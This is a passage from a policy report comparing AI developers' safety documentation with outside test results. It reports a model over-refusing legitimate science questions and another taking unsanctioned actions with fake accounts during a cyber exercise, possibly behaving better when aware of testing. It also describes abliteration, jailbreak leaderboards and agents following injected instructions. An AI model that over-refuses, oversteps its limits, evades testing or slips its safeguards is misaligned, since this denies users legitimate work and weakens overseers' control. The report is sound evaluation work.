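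These tests have numerical thresholds, and in that respect they are more specific than many American safety frameworks. But they cover what a chatbot says, above all about politics. The 2024 document mentions severe risks only in a general passage, which asks developers to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for the use of AI in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. It sets no test questions or pass mark for any of these risks.

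Political control may also be growing. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) cites research by the Resilience Innovation Lab and the Strategic China Policy Group, which found that China has increasingly written political requirements into its technical standards for generative AI.

The filing duty covers public services, not the release of model weights. Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts organisations that develop generative AI but don't offer it to the public in China. A company can therefore upload a model to Hugging Face without filing, although DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax all run chatbots in China and need approval for those. Officials could presumably have stopped these companies from uploading their models. In *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* (Tech Policy Press, August 2026), Graham Webster infers that Beijing didn't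 consider the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

#### Why the results are not public

The Interim Measures do not require the CAC or the company to publish an assessment, and Article 19 obliges the officials and institutions involved to keep state secrets, trade secrets and personal information confidential.

There are also practical reasons for secrecy. A published list of blocked keywords would help users get around the block, and it would be an official list of subjects the government doesn't want people to discuss. A company that knew the officials' questions in advance could train its model to pass them. But these reasons don't justify withholding an overall score, and the Interim Measures don't forbid a company from publishing its own.

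A service on the CAC's list of approved services should have met the minimum scores for acceptable answers and refusals when its developer applied. But the list doesn't show its scores or whether the developer repeated the tests after updating the model.

### Industry promises and national frameworks

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, also signed safety commitments that go beyond content. The AI Industry Alliance, a body with close ties to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, drew up the commitments. They include setting up safety teams, testing models for dangerous behaviour, being more transparent about safety work and supporting research on frontier risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* treats the commitments as one of the main developments of that winter.

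The promise on transparency is too vague to establish whether a developer has kept it for a particular model. It doesn't specify a document, a deadline or a list of risks, so DeepSeek could publish V4 without safety results and still say that it was keeping the promise.

The government's statements about severe risks have become more detailed. TC260 published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later that covered loss of human control and the misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Concordia AI reported on version 3.0 in September 2026, and wrote the same month that China's AI regulator had drawn attention to loss of control and to the combination of AI and biology. These frameworks are guidance, so developers are not legally required to follow them.

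China has generally added AI to existing laws instead of passing a separate AI law. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found that one such revision created no new binding duties for AI developers and did not directly address the use of their models in cyberattacks.

In February 2025, several leading institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), which describes itself as the counterpart of the British and American AI safety institutes. At the association's safety session at the World AI Conference that July, the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI to make weapons of mass destruction, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. The same month, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks, with thresholds much like those in American companies'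 frameworks. Lack of expertise is therefore a poor explanation for the gaps in Chinese companies' reports.

#### State-backed testing

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, also tests models. In February 2026 it released the second version of its AI Safety Benchmark, the first to include frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. In one round of testing, described in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, companies volunteer their models, CAICT tests them in June and July, and it then issues certificates and publicises results.

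CAICT has mostly reported these results without naming the models, which makes them less useful to the public. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that in late 2025, for example, CAICT found that most of the coding models it had tested lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. This is an important finding about the industry, but it doesn't help a customer choose a model. Companies also risk little by taking part, because they can advertise the certificate they get for a good result, while bad results are usually published only in aggregate.

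CAICT's priorities may also affect which risks developers test for. In a report from the same period, CAICT accepted that highly capable AI could escape human control, but ranked this risk as a medium-to-low priority because it thought an escape unlikely in the near term. In July 2026, officials began work on another benchmark for large models. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes the benchmark as a response to concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

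#### The November 2026 comparison of 24 countries

Other countries besides China also have weak arrangements for checking developers' work. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a study led by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh for the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-hosted organisation, assessed how prepared 24 countries were for frontier AI risks. It used 22 indicators and public information up to August 31, 2026. Most countries did relatively well on having institutions, but worse on technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

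The study is more informative about governments than about companies, and Qiao and colleagues warn against reading it as a ranking. It relies on public information, so a country that does its checking in private can look less prepared than it is. A count of safety documents has the same limitation.

For risks with widespread and irreversible consequences, Qiao and colleagues recommend that developers evaluate dangerous capabilities before deployment and set thresholds in advance. They also want safety evidence that others can compare and review. The listed contributors include staff from Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax, though they may only have supplied comments, and the study doesn't represent their employers' positions. Still, people at both companies are evidently familiar with the kind of evidence missing from the Qwen3 and MiniMax-M1 reports.

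### Tested in private or not tested

A Chinese model with no published safety results may still have undergone extensive testing, but the likelihood depends heavily on the type of risk.

Chinese developers with public chatbots almost certainly test them privately for political and other prohibited content, because they can't legally open a general chatbot to the Chinese public without doing so. DeepSeek V4 has no published safety results, but that doesn't mean DeepSeek never tested what its chatbot says. A private filing is still no substitute for publication, especially for users abroad, who may care mostly about questions the CAC doesn't ask.

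A filing is hardly evidence that a company tested for risks from weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, since it can meet every numerical requirement without doing so. Outsiders have to rely on scattered hints. Moonshot certainly tested K3.1 Pro for hacking, because it published the scores. Zhipu said it had run safety evaluations on GLM-5 but gave no details, so it is unclear whether they covered severe risks. In September 2025 the South China Morning Post reported, citing an unnamed source, that DeepSeek evaluated its models for frontier risks, including the ability to copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks. If that is true, DeepSeek had relevant results and left them out of its public documents. There is even less evidence about Alibaba and MiniMax.

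The 813 releases that SemiAnalysis counted as having no safety disclosure probably fall into several groups. Many were probably small or specialised models that nobody tested for severe risks, and perhaps didn't need to. Some were models used in chatbots whose developers had filed content assessments. A few may have had dangerous-capability evaluations that remain private. Public information isn't enough to estimate the size of each group well.

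Published results would still leave some doubt. In 2025, Concordia AI launched a platform to monitor models from 15 developers around the world for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. One reason, according to *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, is that developers' own assessments are not standardised or independently verified. This criticism applies to American developers too, but their longer documents give outsiders specific claims to check.

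Chinese developers could clear up much of the uncertainty without publishing anything sensitive. For each model, a company could list the dangerous-capability tests it had run and their dates, but leave out the scores. Readers could then tell whether the company had withheld a result or never run a test, and the list would be of little use to an attacker or a competitor.

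## Model cards and usage policies for open-weight models

Chinese developers, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and Amazon have all published model weights. Documentation matters in a different way for these models because a developer that publishes weights gives up most of its other means of preventing harm.

If the system card for a hosted model leaves out a problem, the company's staff may still know about it and can act on it. But once a developer releases a model's weights, it can't see what people do with the model or recall their copies.

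People who modify a model depend even more on the developer's documentation. Suppose a software firm downloads a model, trains it further on medical text and sells the result. The firm doesn't get the developer's filters, internal test results or safety staff. If the card doesn't mention that further training can weaken the model's refusals, the firm has to find that out for itself. Someone else may then build on the firm's version and write a new card that leaves out the original warnings. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* calls this loss of information "documentation decay".

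Refusals also protect less when anyone can edit the weights. A technique called abliteration compares the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts to find the pattern associated with refusing, then edits the weights to suppress it. This takes far less computing power than training a model. More than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored" were on Hugging Face in July 2026, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Many people probably use them for harmless reasons, such as writing violent fiction or testing their own security. Testing how often the original model refuses reveals little about what these copies will do, so a more useful model card reports what the model can do without its refusals, ideally after someone has deliberately tried to make it dangerous.

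### The 500 most-downloaded models

Five researchers in South Korea studied the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 11, 2026. They checked each model's page for a card, a usage policy and a licence, and searched the card for safety-related keywords.

| What the researchers looked for | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| "Safety-specific fields" | 376 | 75.2% |
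| An explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| A usage policy | 106 | 21.2% |

Almost certainly fewer than three quarters of popular open models come with safety information, because the second figure appears to include every model whose card contained at least one keyword. The researchers took their 12 risk categories from a US government guide to generative AI, and some of the keywords they chose for each category are very common words. The sentences below are invented, but each would count as a match.

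| Harmless sentence | Matching word | Risk category |
|---|---|---|
| The model has strong reasoning capabilities. | capabilities | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear |
| Check our website for availability. | availability | Information security |
| We trained the model on synthetic data. | synthetic | Obscene, degrading or abusive content |
| Install the package in a new environment. | environment | Environmental impacts |

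The word "capabilities" is also on the information security list, so the first sentence alone would count toward two categories. These were also the two most common categories, with 288 models matching for information security and 256 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Even a relevant match may be only a warning that the model could produce harmful content, so these counts don't show that half of these models come with tests for weapons risks.

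The keyword search is better evidence of missing information. About a quarter of the models (124) had either no card or a card with none of these words. Some of these models may still have safety results in a linked report or in a language other than English, but someone who read only the card would very probably have learned nothing about the model's risks.

*AI Transparency Atlas*, the December 2025 review of 100 Hugging Face cards, rated coverage of each of 11 topics as "detailed", "mentioned only" or "absent". About 65% of the cards addressed safety evaluation, often superficially. About 60% addressed bias, and a similar share named uses for which the model was unsuitable. This method is better than a keyword search because it separates actual results from passing remarks. The two studies used different samples and methods, so the ten-point gap between 65% and 75.2% doesn't show that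 documentation improved. A count that required a named test and a score would surely be lower than either figure.

The review also helps explain why a study might search model cards by keyword. The 100 cards and five documents from leading developers that it covered used 947 different section names, including 97 for information about how to use a model, so a search for a section called "Safety" would miss much of the relevant text.

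#### Differences between vendors

In the 500-model study, the developer's identity predicted the number of safety keywords much better than the model's popularity did. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation. Cards from Meta and Google tended to have more keywords, and cards for Alibaba's Qwen models had fewer. Models from Mistral and DeepSeek, as well as OpenAI's gpt-oss, ranged from sparsely to extensively documented. When the researchers compared the cards' text by computer, several developers' cards formed distinct groups, which suggests that each of these developers reuses a template.

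A long card will contain more keywords than a short one, so the ranking of vendors partly reflects length. The finding on popularity is more worrying, because it suggests that developers don't take more care with models that millions of people download. The templates offer a fairly easy remedy, though. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample, so Alibaba could improve almost a fifth of these cards by changing one template.

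### Usage policies and licences

For an open-weight model, a usage policy may be the only place where the developer forbids harmful uses. The researchers counted usage policies for only 106 of the 500 models. For 89 of these, the policy was part of a custom licence, such as Meta's licence for Llama. The other 17 were Google's Gemma models, which have a separate policy.

The researchers did not count Alibaba's usage policy for Qwen because neither the model cards nor the licences refer to it. Counting it for all 96 Qwen models would raise the share from 21.2% to 40.4%. Leaving it out seems right, because someone who downloads a Qwen model and reads everything that comes with it would not learn that the policy exists.

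Most of the models, 307 in total, had permissive licences, including 223 with Apache 2.0 and 63 with MIT. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* identifies several obstacles to enforcing a usage policy alongside a licence like these:

- A permissive licence is a one-sided grant of permission, so users don't have to agree to anything. A usage policy generally binds people only if they accept it, and American courts have been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to.
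- Apache 2.0 grants broad rights to use and share the work. A separate document that takes some of those rights away conflicts with the licence, and the licence may well prevail.
- The developer usually has no way to find out who is breaking the rules.

A custom licence resolves the conflict between the two documents but doesn't make breaches easier to detect. It may also be hard to enforce. These licences rest largely on copyright, which generally protects work by human authors, and courts haven't settled whether it covers model weights produced by a training process. If it doesn't, the developer would have to rely on contract law, which is harder to use against someone who got the model from a third party.

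The researchers propose rewriting Apache 2.0 for AI models and attaching a usage policy. The main drawback is that the new licence would not be open source in the usual sense, because the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, doesn't accept licences that exclude particular fields of use. Many developers choose Apache 2.0 because corporate lawyers already know it, so they may be reluctant to switch.

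A usage policy can have some effect even if no court would enforce it. Large companies tend to follow licence terms, and a hosting site can cite a policy when it removes a model. But Stokel-Walker found that Hugging Face had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while many other models without safeguards stayed up. Usage policies probably influence people who would have behaved reasonably well anyway and do little to stop a determined attacker.

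### What OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and Amazon published

The four companies combined safety tests and usage rules in very different ways. In the table, "unclear" means it is not known whether Amazon published safety test results.

| Model | Licence | Usage policy | Dangerous-capability results | Results after deliberate retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI gpt-oss (August 2025) | Apache 2.0 | A few lines, separate | Yes | Yes |
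| Meta Llama 3.1 (July 2024) | Meta's own | Detailed, in the licence | Yes | None found |
| Meta Llama 4 (April 2025) | Meta's own | Detailed, in the licence | Tests mentioned, no results | None found |
| Mistral Large 3 (December 2025) | Apache 2.0 | None in the licence | None found | None found |
| Amazon Ergo (December 2026) | Amazon's own | Detailed, in the licence | Unclear | Unclear |

#### gpt-oss

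OpenAI released two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had postponed the release for more safety tests, noting that the company couldn't take the weights back. OpenAI called the main document a model card rather than a system card because other people would build the systems around the models. It warned that some of those people would need to add their own safeguards to match the protection in OpenAI's products.

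OpenAI tested the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as released, and it did not reach the company's High threshold for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. OpenAI then retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible in the first two areas, a method its researchers call malicious fine-tuning. For biology, the researchers trained it on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a test system to find hidden text. The retrained versions still fell short of High, and they did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI already offered. Outside experts, including the evaluation group METR, reviewed the method.

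This is the best evidence that any of the four companies published, because it comes closest to what a well-funded attacker could do with the weights. But it describes the attacks of August 2025. People can apply newer training methods and better tools to the same weights for years, so the result will become less reassuring.

OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with other open models. On most of the biology tests, at least one of them came close to the retrained version, so OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss wouldn't significantly advance what open models could do. Moonshot used a similar relative standard for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The argument is reasonable for a single release, but if every developer compares its model with the previous one, many small increases in capability could add up to a large one that no developer had to justify.

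The usage policy is much less extensive than the tests. It mainly requires users to obey applicable law, so it adds few restrictions. OpenAI was evidently relying on the model's limited abilities rather than rules to keep the release safe.

#### Llama

Meta's early Llama releases combined a detailed usage policy with substantive safety tests. In its July 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models, Meta described a trial in which 62 employees attempted hacking tasks, first with only the internet and then with the model as well. In another trial, teams of two had six hours to plan a fictitious chemical or biological attack, some with the model and some without. Meta found no significant benefit from the model in either trial. Small trials can miss modest effects, but they directly measure how much a model helps a person, which benchmark scores don't. Meta later published much less about its tests of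 Llama 4.

*AI Transparency Atlas* lists safeguards and critical risks among the main subjects of the Llama 4 card. This is compatible with the missing results, since a card can discuss a risk at some length without reporting a test. A keyword search would not distinguish a discussion of a risk from a reported test.

Llama's usage policy is part of the licence, so a user who breaks it can lose the right to use the model. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had used an early Llama model to build a tool for military intelligence. Meta's policy prohibited military use, and the company said that this use was unauthorised. But ending the researchers' licence would not have removed the weights from their computers. Meta could object only because Reuters had noticed published papers about the tool, and misuse that nobody discloses would be much harder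 to detect.

#### Mistral

Of the four, Mistral has published the least about safety. It released its first model, Mistral 7B, under the Apache 2.0 license in September 2023 and warned that the chat version had no moderation mechanisms. The warning was useful, but it did not report test results. More than two years later, Mistral released Mistral Large 3 under the same license, and the Future of Life Institute found no published results from dangerous-capability tests for it.

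Some of Mistral's other models have had stricter licences. Mistral Large 2, for example, was free for research, but companies needed a separate agreement to use it commercially. This restriction protects the developer's income and has little to do with misuse, so a custom licence alone is not evidence that a developer has addressed safety.

#### Ergo

Amazon released Ergo, a model for programming and office tasks, on December 1, 2026. Its licence also mixes commercial and safety terms. Anyone can run, modify and redistribute the model for free, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). A company that offers it as a hosted service needs a separate agreement if it and its affiliates together have revenue of more than $20 million in any 12 months.

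The usage policy is in the same document and always applies. KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) reports that the policy bans fraud, attacks on other people's systems and deliberately bypassing the model's safeguards. For decisions about credit, medicine, employment or law, users must provide human oversight, test the system and inform the people who use it. Amazon also states that it didn't design or test Ergo for uses that the EU classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. This statement is a legal precaution, but it is also useful because a company planning such a product now knows it would have to do the testing itself.

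The ban on bypassing safeguards had little immediate effect. KIberblick found that people were sharing altered versions on Hugging Face by December 2, one day after the release. Using these versions breaks the licence, but the licence could be harder to enforce because it doesn't specify which country's law applies or which courts would hear a dispute.

In the launch post, Amazon (2026) compares Ergo with other models on 12 benchmarks of programming, science and office work, none of which measures safety. Ergo scored 74.2% on DeepSWE, a programming test, slightly above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 71.2%, but was well behind on the other programming tests. Ergo's programming skill makes cybersecurity results especially relevant, although skill at programming doesn't translate directly into skill at hacking.

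It is unclear whether Amazon has published any safety evaluations of Ergo, its open-weight model. The company reported evaluating its closed models Nova Premier and Nova 2.0 Lite for risks involving weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Its safety framework calls for such an assessment before every release, so Amazon probably assessed Ergo too. Tests of the closed models wouldn't be enough for Ergo, since its weights are public.

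### Whether open weights are themselves transparent

Some supporters of open models would say that a model with open weights and a short model card is more transparent than a closed one with a 300-page system card. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in a July 2024 letter that open models should be safer because many people can examine them. Anyone with the weights can test the model without asking permission, remove its refusals to see what it can do, or study how it works internally. The developer can't replace a copy that someone has saved, so a researcher can repeat an old test on exactly the same model. With a closed model, outsiders have to rely on the company's account and whatever access it allows.

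Publishing weights lets outsiders check many of the developer's claims, which a document alone can't do. But the weights are billions of numbers that nobody can simply read, and they don't show which tests the developer ran, which results worried it, or what threshold it would have considered too dangerous. Outsiders also can't reliably reconstruct the training data from them.

Examining a large model is expensive too. The smallest official version of Ergo is 626 gigabytes and needs at least four or eight of the latest data-centre graphics cards, depending on the type of card, according to KIberblick. Retraining it to find the worst case would take more. A few government institutes, companies and well-funded labs can do this, but a small firm choosing a model usually can't. Biological testing also requires specialists, who are scarce.

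The more serious problem is that outsiders can start examining the weights only when everyone else gets them, including people who want to misuse them. If a researcher finds a dangerous ability a month later, the finding may help defenders prepare, but it comes too late to affect the release.

Developers that publish weights don't seem to document risks more thoroughly than closed developers, since the two groups scored about the same on Stanford's indicators for risks and safeguards. A developer could publish its test results a few weeks before the weights, so that it could still delay the release if readers found a serious problem.

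## Whether better-documented models prove safer in outside tests

People who object to a release without safety documentation often assume that the model is less safe. Outside testers can check this, because they don't need a system card to find out whether a model will help with a dangerous request. Tests that several groups ran in 2025 and 2026 loosely support the assumption, but they cover few models and include some exceptions.

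A gap in the documentation can be a safety precaution. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the team behind Apertus, a fully open language model, manually tests every release candidate for safety and can block any that fail. The team withholds the test criteria because they could help someone misuse the model.

### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, published the most direct comparison, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), in July 2026. In the week of July 13, the researchers tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 with 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half were specific technical requests, which outside experts reviewed. The other half were less technical but had an obviously harmful purpose.

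The team then assembled 1,500 jailbreaks, mostly by adapting publicly known techniques. A program combined techniques at random to make 1,000 of them, and an experienced tester chose the combinations for the other 500. Each jailbreak had to succeed on at least half of two small samples of requests before the team tried it on all 72 requests in an area. The team called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of those 72.

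| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 chosen by the tester | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The costs are what an attacker using FAR.AI's tools would spend on average. For Grok 4.5, the figure for cyberattacks alone was $24. The $14,000 is a statistical minimum, because the team found no attack that worked. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, and even if three in every thousand random combinations worked, a sample of 1,000 would miss them all about 5% of the time. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, therefore warns that the result does not certify either model as secure.

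The true numbers for Grok and Gemini are probably higher than those in the table. An automated grader judged the answers. The team checked 600 of them by hand and found that the grader had missed 23.6% of the real successes but counted only 2.3% of the failures as successes. At those error rates, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and would not count as universal.

The test was also narrower than a determined attack, because FAR.AI used only fixed jailbreaks, not methods that adapt to a model's answers. Conditions were nearly identical, except that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at a lower reasoning setting in the first round. Timm and colleagues argue that this can't affect the comparison because they lowered the setting only for models with no universal jailbreaks. That defence is weak, since the setting could have influenced whether any jailbreak got past the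 first round, but the difference in settings is unlikely to explain a gap between 385 and zero.

#### How the results compare with the documents

Grok 4.5 fits the assumption fairly well. SpaceXAI published the model's card late, during the week of FAR.AI's test, and reported in it that the model complied with 0.73% of harmful requests in the company's own jailbreak tests. Both results can be correct because the tests used different jailbreaks and requests, but someone who had read only the card would not have expected FAR.AI's result.

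Gemini 3.1 Pro does not fit well with the idea that better-documented models are safer. In the Future of Life Institute's July table, Google had reported dangerous-capability results for it in all five areas of risk, one more than OpenAI had for GPT-5.5, but it was not one of the two models whose safeguards held in FAR.AI's tests. If Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were counted as the two better-documented models, perhaps because their cards are longer, documentation would match FAR.AI's results perfectly. With only four models, though, a perfect match would occur by chance one time in six even if documentation had nothing to do with safeguards.

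The timing of FAR.AI's tests also favoured Anthropic. Fable 5 came out on June 9 with a very long system card. Three days later the US government restricted access because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reports that Anthropic restored access on July 1, after addressing the problem. FAR.AI therefore tested safeguards that Anthropic had just repaired, and the long system card had not prevented the jailbreak.

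OpenAI may have had a different advantage, since FAR.AI had earlier worked with it to test GPT-5 and improve its safeguards, according to *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*. Some of what OpenAI learned could have carried over to GPT-5.6, although FAR.AI had also reported a separate problem to Google.

Strict safeguards can also block legitimate questions, a drawback that FAR.AI didn't measure. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how the testing company Vals AI gave Fable 5 a set of graduate-level science questions. The model scored 93.18% when an older Claude model answered the questions Fable 5 refused, but 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Part of Fable 5's security evidently comes from refusing legitimate questions.

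### Rankings that cover more developers

A table by the Future of Life Institute (2025) gives results for six developers' models on HELM Safety, a set of five public tests that Stanford maintains. All six models scored at least 0.92 out of 1 on four of the tests. They differed widely only on HarmBench, which measures how reliably a model refuses harmful requests. The HarmBench scores appear below beside each company's points on the ten indicators for risks and safeguards in Stanford's transparency index.

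| Developer | Stanford risks and safeguards (of 10) | Model tested | HarmBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 7 | GPT-5 | 0.98 |
| Anthropic | 7 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 |
| Meta | 1 | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 |
| Google | 3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | R1 | 0.47 |
| xAI | 0 | Grok 4 | 0.40 |

The two rankings are similar, with a rank correlation of about 0.81 (1 would mean an identical order). If they were unrelated, a match at least this close would occur about 4% of the time. This is probably the best numerical support for the assumption, but it is fragile because it rests on six companies and one of five tests, and the transparency scores partly concern earlier models, such as Grok 3 instead of Grok 4.

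Other rankings are similar at the top and bottom but differ in the middle. In August 2026, F5 Labs (2026), part of a company that sells security products, added Fable 5 at the top of its ranking and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. But an open-weight Qwen3.5 model from Alibaba scored 93.18 out of 100 for security in F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026), slightly above OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini at 92.37. Alibaba had published no dangerous-capability results for its flagship model by that summer.

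Zhipu is even harder to classify. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) tested AI agents in simulated tasks and ranked Zhipu's GLM-5.1 second only to the Claude models, ahead of several closed models. A month later, F5 Labs (2026) gave the newer GLM-5.2 a security score of only 46.58. Zhipu may have weakened its safeguards between the two versions, but it seems more likely that the tests measure different things. Either way, Zhipu's thin documentation would have been a poor predictor of at least one of these results.

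### The US government's tests of Chinese models

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three DeepSeek models with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely, on average, to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task.

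Less than two weeks earlier, DeepSeek had rated the original R1 about as safe as GPT-4o in its own safety report. The two findings don't strictly conflict, because CAISI tested an updated R1 against newer American models. But anyone who read only DeepSeek's report would have come away much more reassured.

CAISI's design probably widened the gap. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that the testers ran model weights locally instead of using the developers' services. They can't have done this with GPT-5 or Opus 4, whose weights are private, but the DeepSeek models ran without the screening that DeepSeek adds to its own chatbot. The 94% figure therefore applies to the downloaded model.

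The evaluation also had a political purpose. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". This purpose affects which models CAISI examines, and an undocumented American model might not have got the same attention. It is not a reason to dismiss the numbers.

CAISI's work on Moonshot's Kimi models is less useful for comparing safeguards. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* gives results for capability and political censorship but none for safeguards. The model solved 40% of the tasks in Cybench, a hacking benchmark, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5. Its answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when testers asked in Chinese, and 7% when they asked in English.

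CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute examined safeguards when they tested Kimi K3 in July 2026. Nothing stopped the model from attempting to write exploits or attack a simulated company network. But the testers had switched off the safeguards on the closed American models, so the comparison with K3 covers only capability. On average, K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps in the network attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders.

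Kimi K3 readily attempted attacks but was worse at them than the strongest American models, which could do far more damage if someone got past their safeguards. A failure like the one that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 could therefore matter more than a weaker model having no safeguard at all.

NIST's CAISI reports that the safeguards on Zhipu's GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those on American models, but that the model appeared more resistant to jailbreaks and hijacking than other Chinese open-weight models.

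Outside testers can also use a developer's documentation to check their own work. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4, it first reproduced the company's published score on a science benchmark to confirm it had set the model up correctly, according to NIST. It could not have checked a safety test this way, because DeepSeek had published no safety scores for V4.

### What outside reviewers found in long documents

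Even a very long document can fail to support its conclusions. The Norwegian research institute Simula reviewed the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and compared it with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, but did not test the models. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results because Anthropic used internal tools, large amounts of computing power or settings that customers don't have.

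Simula's more serious complaint was that the card had a reassuring headline and gave little prominence to the ways the model had become less safe. The card included a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic also reported that the model had become worse at resisting malicious instructions hidden in its input and at handling self-harm. The reviewers found similar problems in OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5. They credited Anthropic with saying more than its competitors about how its models compare with others and about test questions that had leaked into training data.

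The criticism was possible only because Anthropic had published the unfavourable results. A reviewer can't accuse a company of burying a result it never disclosed, so companies with detailed cards will tend to attract more specific criticism than those with none.

Mythos 5 later took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a UK government cybersecurity exercise, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, and it ran without the cyber safeguards that protect Fable 5. Newer models did better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagreed about whether the cause was better training or greater awareness of being tested. If it was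 awareness, good results in outside tests are also weaker evidence of safety than they appear.

#### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes eight claims to support the company's view that its models pose a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend). One claim is that the models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities. Another is that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. In February, Anthropic had rated the risk of such harm "very low".

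METR reviewed that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) largely agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. Their agreement therefore offers little reassurance about more capable models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

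The reviewers describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They gave the company a right to veto publication, but Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

METR had much more access for a second review, which covered the risk that models could automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, and also thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by mid-July. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed the same subject in the February report and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

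The difficulty is partly that nobody yet knows how to measure some of these risks well. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for testing whether increasingly powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies rarely make claims precise enough for anyone to verify. Longer documentation won't solve that problem, but it can make the problem easier to see.

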